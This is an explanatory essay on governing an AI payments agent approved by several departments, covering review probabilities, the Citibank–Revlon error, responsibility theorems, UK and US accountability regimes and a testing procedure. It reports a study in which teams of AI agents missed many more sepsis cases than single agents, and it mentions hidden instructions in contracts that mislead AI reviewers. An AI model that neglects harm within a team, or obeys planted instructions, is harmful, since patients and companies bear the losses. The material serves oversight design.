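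This is the unanimity formula with n = 70. By the same formula, if each of the payments agent's 40 permissions needs a separate approval and each approval has a 99% chance of being granted, the agent gets all of them only 67% of the time.

Governments do carry out programmes, however, so something in the calculation must be wrong. Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 by dropping the assumption that clearances are independent. People who want a project approved can ask again after a refusal, bundle several clearances into one decision, use one agreement to make the next more likely, or scale the project back. If a project team may ask each of the 70 participants a second time, and the chance of agreement is again 99%, the probability of overall success rises from 49% to 99%. If the team instead bundles the 70 clearances into ten decisions with a 99% chance each, the probability rises to 90%.

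Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, goes further, arguing that the paradox depends on the model's assumptions and computations, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case of how organisations carry out programmes. He also suggests that success may require organisations to depend on one another, whereas the original model treats every link between them as another chance to fail. The 0.9 and 0.2 used above have no empirical basis either; they illustrate how errors combine and do not estimate how good any company's reviewers are.

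Bowen's tactics help bad projects as well as good ones. Suppose the three reviewers judge the whole agent, all three must approve, and the team may ask each of them once more after a refusal. If the second review is as careful as the first and independent of it, the share of good agents that pass rises from 73% to 97%, and the share of bad agents that pass rises from 0.8% to 4.7%. That is still a good trade-off, because requiring only two of the three approvals would pass almost the same share of good agents but about twice as many bad ones. But if the team may ask each reviewer up to five times, 30% of bad agents pass.

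A company that allows second requests should therefore limit their number and check what has changed since the refusal. Removing the agent's right to edit bank details makes it safer, but if the team has only reworded the description, a second review gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake about the same agent.

Bundling all the clearances into one meeting has a similar drawback. It saves weeks and lets the departments discuss combinations, but they hear one another's views before deciding. If they write down their findings beforehand, they can keep some independence and still discuss the whole agent.

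### Citibank's accidental repayment of Revlon's loan

In August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a transaction that sent out hundreds of millions of dollars by mistake. *In Re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), a ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes what happened. The cosmetics company Revlon had taken out a seven-year, $1.8 billion loan in 2016. Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders.

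On 11 August, some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and Revlon wanted to pay all the lenders the interest due so far. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so it would not leave the bank.

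Citibank had a "six-eye" procedure for such transactions. An employee of Wipro, an Indian contractor, entered the details, a Wipro manager checked them, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. Flexcube sent money out of the bank by default, because most of the transactions it handled were payments to outsiders. Citibank's manual explained that staff had to set three fields to the wash account to keep the principal inside the bank, but all three people believed that setting one was enough.

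Flexcube sent the lenders the full principal three years before it was due. Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others, who had received more than $500 million, refused, according to the law firm Choate (2022). A federal court sided with the lenders who refused in February 2021. The appeals court overturned that judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment.

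If each of the three had had an independent 20% chance of missing the mistake, they would all have missed it in only 0.8% of cases. But they shared the same wrong belief about Flexcube, so the second and third had almost no chance of catching it. They came from two employers and different levels of seniority, but none of them knew how the three fields worked. A fourth approver with the same understanding of the software would have approved the payment too.

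The way they asked for approval probably also made the error harder to catch. The person who entered the transaction told the checker by email that the principal was going to the wash account, and the checker told the senior manager the same. Each request therefore gave the next person the answer they were supposed to check. Hospitals try to avoid this with independent double checks of high-risk drugs, in which the second nurse works out the dose without seeing the first nurse's result.

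A different kind of check would probably have worked better. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money for the interest, so software that compared the amounts coming in and going out would have found a gap of hundreds of millions of dollars. That comparison does not depend on anyone's beliefs about the three fields. A phone call to the supplier's old number would be a similar check on the forklift invoice, because it brings in information that none of the manufacturer's departments has.

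The case shows that the number of signatures on a transaction is a poor guide to how many separate checks it has had. The six-eye procedure may still have stopped many other errors, which would not have reached the courts.

### Experiments on the four-eyes principle

Companies and governments also use a second approver to prevent corruption. The four-eyes principle requires at least two people to take part in a decision, on the theory that a briber then has to bribe both. Economists have tested it with bribery games, in which participants playing a briber and an official can profit from a corrupt deal.

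Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, notes that the principle has a strong reputation as a safeguard against corruption, but that neither theory nor evidence had justified it. In his experiment, the principle increased corrupt behaviour. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required two people on the briber's side instead. This had no effect when participants played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Other experiments have found less corruption under the four-eyes principle, at least until a well-informed go-between removed the uncertainty the second person had created.

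The mixed results make sense if two people who decide together influence each other. A second person may object to a corrupt deal, but their agreement may also make it feel more acceptable. The multiplication in the unanimity formula doesn't account for either effect.

Colleagues in a company approve many decisions together, which is more like the repeated game than a single round. That is mildly encouraging, but Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch paired the bribers rather than the officials who had to resist them. The experiments also concern people who are tempted to do wrong, whereas a finance clerk who mistakenly approves a payment to a fraudster gains nothing from it. Bribery games are therefore weak evidence about the honest mistakes that matter most when departments approve an agent. They are more relevant to separation of duties, which is partly meant to stop dishonest employees, and their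 results suggest that a company should not rely on the mere presence of a second person to stop them.

### AI systems as approvers

A company with too many actions for its staff to review may have AI systems do some of the reviewing, which would largely remove the cost that limits the number of human approvers. Sah and Stiglitz argue that only the cost of reviewing keeps organisations from making perfect decisions. If reviewers are independent and the required share of approvals lies between p₂ and p₁, errors disappear as the number of reviewers grows. With 21 such reviewers who each pass 90% of good agents and 20% of bad ones, a simple majority would approve almost every good agent and only 0.1% of the bad ones.

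Twenty-one AI reviewers would be cheap and fast, but probably not independent. If they all run on the same language model with the same instructions, they are closer to one reviewer asked 21 times. They may also read the same documents, so a misleading sentence in the forklift invoice could cause the same error in the payments agent and every system that checks its work. If the other 20 reviewers all copy the first one's decision in half of all cases, the majority passes 10% of bad agents instead of 0.1%. Models from different developers would probably share fewer errors, but they still learn from much of the same text.

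AI reviewers do have one advantage over departments, because a company can show each of them the whole task. A model that sees the invoice, supplier record and contract together could recognise a combination harm that no department would. One such reviewer may be worth more than several that each examine one department's part. But it needs access to all three departments' data, so a company that wants to keep settlement terms confidential has to decide whether to let the reviewer see them.

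Fixed rules are less likely to share an AI reviewer's mistakes. For example, a rule that blocks payment for three days after any change of bank details works the same way however convincing the invoice is. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would do most for the security of AI. Frameworks for managing and auditing agents' permissions ranked third. The report calls for granular permissions that policy can govern. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from its recommendations, although RAND, the research institute that employs several of the others, had independent reviewers check for such bias.

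A company can also measure how often its reviewers, human or AI, miss the same faults. It can give them descriptions of agents with planted faults, including some that arise only from a combination of permissions, and record which ones each reviewer misses. If two reviewers each miss 20% of the faults and their errors are independent, about 4% of the faults should get past both. If 15% do, the second reviewer adds little, and the company would do better to replace that reviewer with one who looks at different evidence.

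## One accountable owner or shared responsibility

When several departments approve an AI agent and it causes a loss, the company has to decide who is accountable for the loss. It can make one person accountable for everything the agent does, or it can make each department accountable for its own part, since procurement knows most about supplier records and finance knows most about payments.

British banking has gone furthest towards naming individuals. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of British banks and insurers, quotes what the commission wrote in 2013 in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020): "A buck that does not stop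 with an individual stops nowhere." Its sister regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), took the same position on AI in November 2026. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), it reminded firms using AI agents that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

Supporters of shared responsibility usually appeal to expertise or fairness. Bovens thinks it morally best to judge each person by their own contribution, and Schmitz and colleagues want the departments that use an agent to do much of the oversight. Company boards have long been collectively accountable for a firm's direction, and guidance from NIST, the US standards body, lets several officials jointly authorise one system.

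### Two departments with vetoes

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves a theorem that seems to favour a single owner. The paper counts a party as responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the procedure, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. If two or more parties are responsible for the same outcome, the procedure allows diffusion of responsibility.

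Suppose procurement decides whether the payments agent may run, and finance then decides too, knowing procurement's answer. Either can refuse.

| Procurement | Finance | Result | Who is responsible for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | The agent runs | Both |
| Approves | Refuses | The agent does not run | Finance |
| Refuses | Does not get to decide | The agent does not run | Nobody |

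If procurement and finance both approve an agent and it pays a fraudster, both are responsible, because either could have prevented the loss by refusing, and each can blame the other. If only finance refuses, it alone is responsible for the loss of a possibly useful agent, because it could have let the agent run. If procurement refuses, nobody is responsible for that loss, because finance never had a say and procurement could not have guaranteed that the agent would run, since finance might have refused.

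*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives another example of such a responsibility gap. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If the board refuses and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, neither is responsible under the definition, because the board could not guarantee clemency on its own and the governor could not overrule the board. Most people would still blame the board, which is a reason to treat the definition with care.

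### The theorem

Naumov and Tao's theorem covers procedures in which the parties decide one after another. Such a procedure avoids diffusion of responsibility only if every path through it reaches a point where one party alone can choose any of the possible outcomes. They call this an elected dictatorship because the earlier steps only settle who will decide. If there are two parties, one of them must have that power from the start.

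Suppose finance makes the final decision to approve or refuse. If procurement could have ruled out approval earlier, both could have prevented it, so both are responsible if it happens. To avoid shared responsibility, no one else can have the power to rule out an outcome beforehand, so whoever takes the last step decides everything.

With three departments, procurement could choose only whether finance or legal gets the case, and the chosen department would then approve or refuse the agent by itself. No department would control the outcome from the start, and only one would be responsible for each decision. This doesn't work with two departments, because procurement would either have to pass every case to finance or be free to keep any case for itself, so one of them would have all the power.

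Many companies would prefer a compromise in which finance can object but an executive can overrule it. Suppose the chief operating officer (COO) proposes the agent and can go ahead even if finance objects. If the agent runs, the COO alone is responsible, because finance could not have stopped it. If finance objects and the COO gives way, both are responsible for the agent not running.

This compromise makes one person responsible for any harm the agent does, but finance loses its veto, which is a serious drawback when only finance can recognise a particular fault.

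### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes perfect information, meaning that each party knows every earlier decision. In a real company, finance may not know that procurement has widened the agent's access since the last review.

It also excludes simultaneous votes. Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without giving anyone sole power. But if three people vote, none of them alone can guarantee a different result, so under the same definition nobody is responsible for the result. A company that switched from vetoes to secret majority votes would replace diffusion with a responsibility gap.

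Naumov and Tao count it as diffusion whenever two parties could each have prevented a harm, and they consider diffusion undesirable in general. Yet companies often want more than one party to have that power. A bank that requires two keys for its vault wants either keyholder to be able to stop a theft. If both turn their keys for a thief, the bank can hold each of them fully responsible, because blame is not a fixed amount to divide between them. The danger is that each keyholder relies on the other to check who is asking. The theorem doesn't address this risk, because it makes no assumptions about how people behave.

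The definition also rests on a disputed principle, that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Naumov and Tao cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for this principle, but he stated it in 1969 to argue that it was false. Even if it is true, being able to prevent something is not enough to make a person responsible for it. The finance clerk could have stopped the forklift payment but had no reason to, because the approval screen did not show the change of account.

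The theorem therefore means that a company cannot both give several departments real vetoes and ensure that only one party could have prevented a harm. Which of the two it should give up depends on how people behave when they share responsibility.

### Teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents for diffusion of responsibility, which it defines as an agent in a team failing to prevent a harm that it would have prevented alone. The paper notes that this differs from Naumov and Tao's definition, so its experiments neither confirm nor refute the theorem.

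In the main task, AI agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, 28 of them sepsis cases. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to at least $1,445, so no program could meet both goals. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

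The researchers gave the whole job either to one agent or to a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and in the basic version the coders could not message one another. Each arrangement was typically run about 30 times on each of five Claude models from Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers.

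With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams scored 59 percentage points lower than single agents. That means 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28 sepsis patients in the test. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap by having separate reviewers check the coders' work, having coders check one another, or having the manager check everyone. They tested each kind of review with and without an instruction to consider the safety of the whole system, and none of the six versions reliably closed the gap. They also tried telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the system's safety, and requiring coders to report concerns to the manager, but neither reliably worked.

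The most effective remedy combined a safety lead with a shared safety specification. The manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and able to change any file, and wrote the specification for everyone before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, only this combination reliably brought teams back to the safety scores of single agents. A safety lead without the specification helped on most models, but less consistently.

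To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it missed sepsis cases and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Safety score compared with the basic team, across all five models | Share of the difference that testing, noticing and fixing account for |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | +13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
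| Team with a safety lead | +26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written specification | +15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and specification | +32 points | 62% |

Single agents scored 24 points higher than basic teams, but the gap shrank to 4 points when the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours, which account for 84% of it. The written specification hardly changed how often teams tested or noticed problems. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made each coder more cautious within their own part.

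The 84% is not proof that diffusion caused the gap. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but only observed who tested, noticed and fixed, so something else may have influenced both these behaviours and the score. The model that read the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, although it had to support every finding with a quotation.

Results were weaker on a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles. They had to keep misinformation out and attract many views, although the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Teams scored only 3 points below single agents with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points below with the other models. A safety lead with a specification was again the most reliable remedy, but Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below single agents. Without a specification, a safety lead made almost no difference on average.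 Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant. Basic teams noticed harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful projects such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation raised the proposals' ethics scores above those of a single agent.

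### From AI teams to human departments

These experiments are most relevant to a company that gives each department its own AI agent. Such a company should not assume that a model which behaves well alone will also behave well in a team, or that having agents review one another will correct any bad behaviour. The experiments used only Claude models, and others may behave differently.

The results may not apply to human departments. The nine agents in a team were copies of one model with a common goal, and any of them could have done the whole job, whereas a procurement clerk cannot do a lawyer's work. Departments also have competing budgets and interests, and their staff can lose their jobs, remember earlier failures and call people they know in other departments. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that AI agents keep to their own part of the work partly because developers train them to follow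 instructions closely. People stay out of other departments' business for different reasons, including rank and fear of giving offence, so a remedy that works on agents may not work on them.

The safety lead could also rewrite any colleague's work without asking, which few human owners can do. That power may be why the role succeeded. Giving one manager the title of owner without it would be closer to telling a coder to care about safety, which did not reliably work.

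### Objections to a single owner

An owner may know too little. No one person at the manufacturer is an expert in supplier records, payments and contract law, so the owner of the payments agent would have to trust what the departments report, as Knight Capital's chief executive trusted his staff.

But the owner's job is to ask what the agent's permissions allow in combination, not to repeat the departments' checks. An owner without legal training can notice that an agent can change a bank account and then pay into it. The objection is more serious when the danger is in a technical detail that only a specialist would recognise. In that case the department has to raise it, and the owner has to make sure that someone is looking for it.

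An owner may also lack power over other departments. Nguyen and colleagues use the term nominal responsibility for cases where someone is formally responsible but has no authority to intervene. They found it in only three passages from the literature they analysed and three passages from their interviews, which shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

An accountable owner must at least be able to switch off the agent without asking anyone. An owner who works in finance cannot normally tell procurement how to run its database, but the company can still grant this power. The departments should accept it more easily than orders about their own work, because switching off the agent doesn't change their systems or records. Some bills will be late, but staff can pay them by hand.

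The third objection is that the owner may become a scapegoat. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame the failure of an automated system on someone who had little control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

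One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and operators had to infer it from a tank that gave misleading information. A pipe whose blockage helped start the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but argues that those mistakes do not explain the accident.

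In the invoice example, the nearest human is the finance clerk who clicked "approve". If no senior person answers for the agent, the company will probably blame the clerk, so sharing responsibility among departments does not prevent a moral crumple zone. A named owner with real power can protect the clerk, because the company then has to ask why the agent was able to change the account. But naming a junior project manager who can neither see the agent's permissions nor stop it only shifts the blame to someone else.

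### The UK Senior Managers regime

Britain has applied individual accountability to a whole industry since March 2016, when the Senior Managers and Certification Regime began for banks. The government extended it to all insurers in December 2018 and most other financial firms a year later. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes the regime as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability.

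Regulators must approve a firm's most senior decision-makers, such as the heads of finance and operations. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of who is responsible for what. According to *Reforming Bank Culture* (Hickman, 2023), the regime also lists 21 specific responsibilities, each of which should go to one individual. The PRA's description, however, allows more than one person to hold a responsibility.

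The regime deals reasonably with the objection about knowledge, because senior managers may delegate and don't automatically answer for every mistake. They must take reasonable steps to control the business they are responsible for, and must take care when they delegate. The PRA may consider the firm's size and complexity when judging those steps. The regime also largely avoids the problem of powerless owners, because it applies to people who already run large parts of a firm.

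Most evidence on the effects of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime comes from asking those involved. In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour for the better. The PRA advises caution about these results because it was questioning firms it regulates. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* found that senior managers at every firm it reviewed could explain what they were accountable for. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and found more caution about risk but less evidence of change among other staff, according to Mondaq.

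The Banking Standards Board, an industry body independent of the regulators, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because the employees were judging their bosses rather than themselves. But the survey covered a growing range of staff and had no comparison group outside the regime.

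Regulators and firms have rarely punished anyone under the regime. In about four and a half years, firms notified the PRA of only 16 disciplinary actions against senior managers, across about 7,850 senior management roles. By January 2023 Hickman could cite only one successful enforcement case, against Jes Staley, who had tried to identify a whistleblower while chief executive of Barclays. The penalty was a fraction of his yearly pay. Hickman thought the regime was sound in principle but disappointing in practice, but acknowledged that cases may have been rare because managers were behaving better.

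The low number of penalties suggests that regulators have not used senior managers as scapegoats, though some managers still fear they will. Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry for *Accountability in UK Financial Services*. Some described more careful decisions and clearer records, while others described a "cover your back" mentality in which managers consult lawyers and avoid risk. The interviewees generally saw little effect on recruitment, contrary to predictions that good candidates would stay away.

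An AI agent's owner who fears blame may also act defensively, by rejecting useful agents or by collecting signatures from every department so that others share the blame. Collecting signatures would bring back the diffusion of responsibility that a single owner is supposed to prevent. Nobody has measured whether the regime reduced the number or cost of failures, so it is better evidence that named managers take their responsibilities seriously than that their firms become safer.

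It also supports a single owner less strongly than the commission's remark about the buck suggests. Under the regime, a named person answers for each area of a firm, so a process that crosses several areas may have no single owner. In a bank, the head of finance answers for financial resources and the head of operations for internal operations and technology. An agent that pays suppliers would involve both, and nobody would answer for the whole process unless the bank decided who should. The PRA also considers individual accountability and the board's collective responsibility complementary.

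It is not yet clear how the regulators will apply this to AI agents. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for firms that develop or use such systems. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), published a week earlier, reported a lawyer's complaint that earlier FCA findings on good practice in AI did little to clarify what the regulator expected. The principle that senior managers remain responsible does not determine which of them is accountable for an agent that works in several of their areas.

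The manufacturer could copy the regime's written statements and add a separate owner for the agent as a whole. Procurement would answer for how bank details change, finance for releasing payments and legal for how the agent uses contracts, and each would keep a veto over its own part. The owner would answer for what the permissions do together and could switch the agent off. If the forklift invoice turned out to be fraudulent, the company would ask the owner why one agent could both change an account and pay into it, and the head of procurement why nobody had phoned the supplier. Naumov and Tao would count this as diffusion, since either the owner or the head of procurement could have prevented the loss, but neither could answer the company's question by blaming the other.

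## How a joint authorisation is carried out

The most detailed rules for letting several officials approve one computer system come from the US government. They predate AI agents, but they address the same problem a company faces when its agent works in three departments. Someone has to examine the whole system, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and put their name to that decision.

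### Accepting risk under the NIST rules

Federal agencies follow NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37 Revision 2, December 2018). Under this framework, a system needs approval from an authorising official, a senior manager who is accountable for it. The system owner, who runs it, assembles a package of documents for this official: a summary, the security and privacy plans, a report from assessors on whether the safeguards work, and a plan for fixing known weaknesses.

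The authorising official can ask a representative to analyse the package but cannot delegate the decision to accept the risk. NIST assumes that some risk remains whatever an agency does, and calls it residual risk. The official can accept it, demand improvements first or refuse. If they accept a known weakness, it stays in the assessment report and staff keep monitoring it, so the official cannot later claim ignorance. An approval comes with conditions and usually an expiry date.

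In a joint authorisation, several officials from one or more organisations authorise the system together. They are collectively accountable for it and jointly accept its risk. Long before they accept that risk, they have to work out together how sensitive the system is, which safeguards it needs, and how staff will test and monitor those safeguards. The authorisation lasts only while the officials agree, so in effect any of them can end it, even after the system has gone live. This protects every department's interests but does not settle who answers for the system as a whole, which is the main argument for adding a single accountable owner.

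### FedRAMP's Joint Authorization Board

The US government applied joint authorisation to cloud computing through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). According to Young's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024), the government set up the program in December 2011 to speed up agencies' move to cloud services. FedRAMP's Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA), could review a service once for all agencies, so that fifty agencies wanting the same email service would not each have to examine its security from scratch.

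The board's approval was provisional. An agency could rely on the review, but its own authorising official still had to accept the risk of using the service. The board could not know what data each agency would store there, and a service safe enough for a meeting-room calendar may not be safe enough for medical records. NIST divides responsibility in the same way for a standard system that an organisation installs at many sites. The official responsible for developing the system authorises it to operate, and the official at each site accepts the risk of using it there.

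A cloud provider could also go to a single agency instead of the board. Both routes could be slow, according to an interview on Federal News Network. They were also expensive. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most approvals cost between $69,000 and $400,000, according to Nextgov's *GSA, OMB lag on FedRAMP improvements, GAO finds* (2024). Agencies and providers also complained about duplicate security reviews, which a shared approval should prevent.

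Agencies nevertheless used the programme more and more. According to GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), authorisations at 24 agencies rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. By GAO's later count, they rose another 60% between 2019 and 2023. These totals cover the whole programme, so they don't show how many services the board handled. In 2019, 15 of the 24 agencies also said they did not always use FedRAMP, and one reported 90 cloud services outside it. The figures don't show whether cost or delay was the reason. Still, a company that introduces joint approval for agents should check how many agents are running without it.

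The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced the board in May 2024. The new FedRAMP Board has seven members, according to *OMB Establishes FedRAMP Board* (Edwards, 2024). They come from the three original departments and from Veterans Affairs, the Air Force, the bank deposit insurer and the federal cybersecurity agency. Federal News Network reported that members serve limited terms and that the chair and vice chair have no vote. In July an OMB memorandum rescinded and replaced the old programme (OMB, 2024).

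Under the new rules, FedRAMP can authorise a service before any agency has agreed to use it. It first offered this to providers who had been waiting for the old board, according to Morrison Foerster's *FedRAMP to the Future*. FedRAMP must also build systems that process authorisation documents automatically. The reform therefore kept a joint board but put more effort into evidence that many agencies can reuse.

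A company can also share the evidence and let each department decide whether to accept its own risk. The manufacturer could test its payments agent once and give all three departments the same report. Each federal agency could judge its own risk more or less alone because it used the cloud service for its own data. But procurement, finance and legal share one agent, so someone also has to accept the risk that arises between them, which three separate acceptances would leave out.

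### Seven steps for an agent

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched a framework to guide companies specifically on AI agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Following it is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published a revised version in May. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and describes how some of them control their own agents.

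*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a related evaluation, in which a company defines what an agent may and may not do, lists the controls the agent needs, tests it in a range of scenarios, and then approves, restricts or rejects it.

The following procedure combines these ideas with NIST's rules. The combination is untested, so the reason given for each step is the failure it would prevent.

| Step | Input | Output | Likely failure |
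|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the systems and departments | The agent's accounts, tools and data sources | Every system it can read or change, with the department that owns it | The list omits tools that staff added after the project plan |
| 2. Find who holds authority in each | Written rules and records of recent decisions | A named person in each department | The person who signs is not the one who usually decides |
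| 3. Let each department set conditions | The list of systems and the agent's purpose | Limits that software can enforce | The limits exist only in the agent's instructions |
| 4. Review the combinations | All permissions and conditions together | Forbidden combinations and extra checks | Each department looks only at its own part |
| 5. Test the whole system | Realistic cases, including fraud and missing approvals | A record of what the agent did at every step | Staff test each department's part separately |
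| 6. Record who accepts the residual risk | The test report and the remaining weaknesses | One senior person's signature | Everyone signs for a part and nobody for the whole |
| 7. Set an expiry date | The signed acceptance | A date on which the agent's access ends | The date passes but the access continues |

### From the list of systems to the conditions

The list should start from the accounts the agent logs in with, because a project plan describes only what the team meant to build. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and issuing all identities from one central system. If the payments agent borrows a clerk's login, a search for agents' accounts will miss it. The list should also include systems that the agent affects only indirectly, because they read records it writes.

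Finding the right person in each department can be difficult. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) distinguishes the authority a company has documented from the authority people exercise, and suggests measuring the difference by comparing decision logs with the rules, mapping who influences whom, and holding structured interviews with staff. Business, technical and governance staff would each have to confirm the result independently, because each group can detect errors the others would miss.

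Suppose procurement's rules require the head of procurement to approve every change of bank details, but the log shows that a senior clerk approved 46 of the last 50. The head can sign for the department, but the clerk knows how such changes go wrong and should help write the conditions. The company also has to decide whether to enforce the rule or change it. Otherwise the agent may send its requests to a manager who has not handled one in years. The log can be misleading, since the person who clicked to approve a change may not be the one who made the decision. Shariff presents the method as a research proposal and has not yet tried it in a company.

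Each department then sets its conditions. IMDA advises companies to enforce them through access controls where they can. In one of its case studies, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data-privacy technology, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it.

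The description mentions only one director, although the agent also moves money. In a company where finance controls the bank account, the finance director would also need to agree to the ceiling. Departments may also set conflicting conditions. If finance wants to pay within two days to earn a discount and procurement wants five days to confirm a new account, the agent cannot satisfy both, and someone senior to both departments has to choose.

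### Reviewing and testing the whole

NIST warns that dividing a large system into parts and rating each one separately can leave weak points where the parts meet. It therefore tells agencies to examine the connections and information flows between them. Sure calls the equivalent problem in agents "uncontrolled composition".

Conditions set by different departments can combine badly, just as permissions can. Suppose finance blocks payments for three working days after any change of bank account, so that someone has time to catch a mistake. Procurement has a second employee review all changed accounts, but only on Monday mornings. If the agent enters a false account number just after Monday's review, the block ends on Wednesday evening, and the agent can pay into that account on Thursday and Friday before the next review. With a limit of €50,000 a day, the company could lose €100,000. Each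 condition is sensible, and neither department would find the problem by checking only its own, but a daily review would catch the false number before the block ends.

The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, avoids some combinations by default. Many of its software suppliers now build agents into their products. MSD confines each agent to its supplier's own system, because the supplier may not have tested how the agent behaves in other companies' systems. This leaves fewer combinations to review, but it also rules out the cross-system work that the manufacturer wants its agent to do.

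The next step is to test the agent on complete tasks. IMDA recommends recording what the agent does at each stage, including which tools it calls and whether it asks for approval when it should. If several agents work together, the company should test them separately and as a group. Sure adds cases with out-of-date information, conflicting policies and missing approvals. For the payments agent, the tests should include a false invoice from a familiar supplier, a contract with a hidden instruction, and a genuine change of account while the usual approver is on holiday.

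A test by the property company City Developments Limited and the consultancy Knovel shows how to check the boundaries between departments. The test covered four business areas and used seven user accounts with different access rights. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and tried to obtain forbidden information through a series of indirect questions. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those given to authorised users to see whether any restricted information had leaked.

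Google and the Singapore government tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application did not need. The reasons it recorded were sometimes that the details were relevant and sometimes that it had to pass on everything. These reasons suggested how to correct its instructions, although IMDA cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not be the real cause of its actions.

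Showing that an agent rarely makes errors takes many tests. If an agent makes no errors in 100 independent runs, its true error rate could be as high as 3%, because an agent with that rate would get through 100 runs without an error about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 error-free runs. Even then, the result applies only to cases like those in the test, and fraudsters will look for cases the test didn't cover.

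A company can also begin with a limited release. NIST lets an official authorise a system for a short live test with few users and extra monitoring. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, did something similar with AI coding assistants from October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use them, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and tested its safeguards against attacks before extending access to other agencies. It reports that the first phase revealed network problems and too many approval requests, but gives no figures for errors or incidents.

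### Acceptance and expiry

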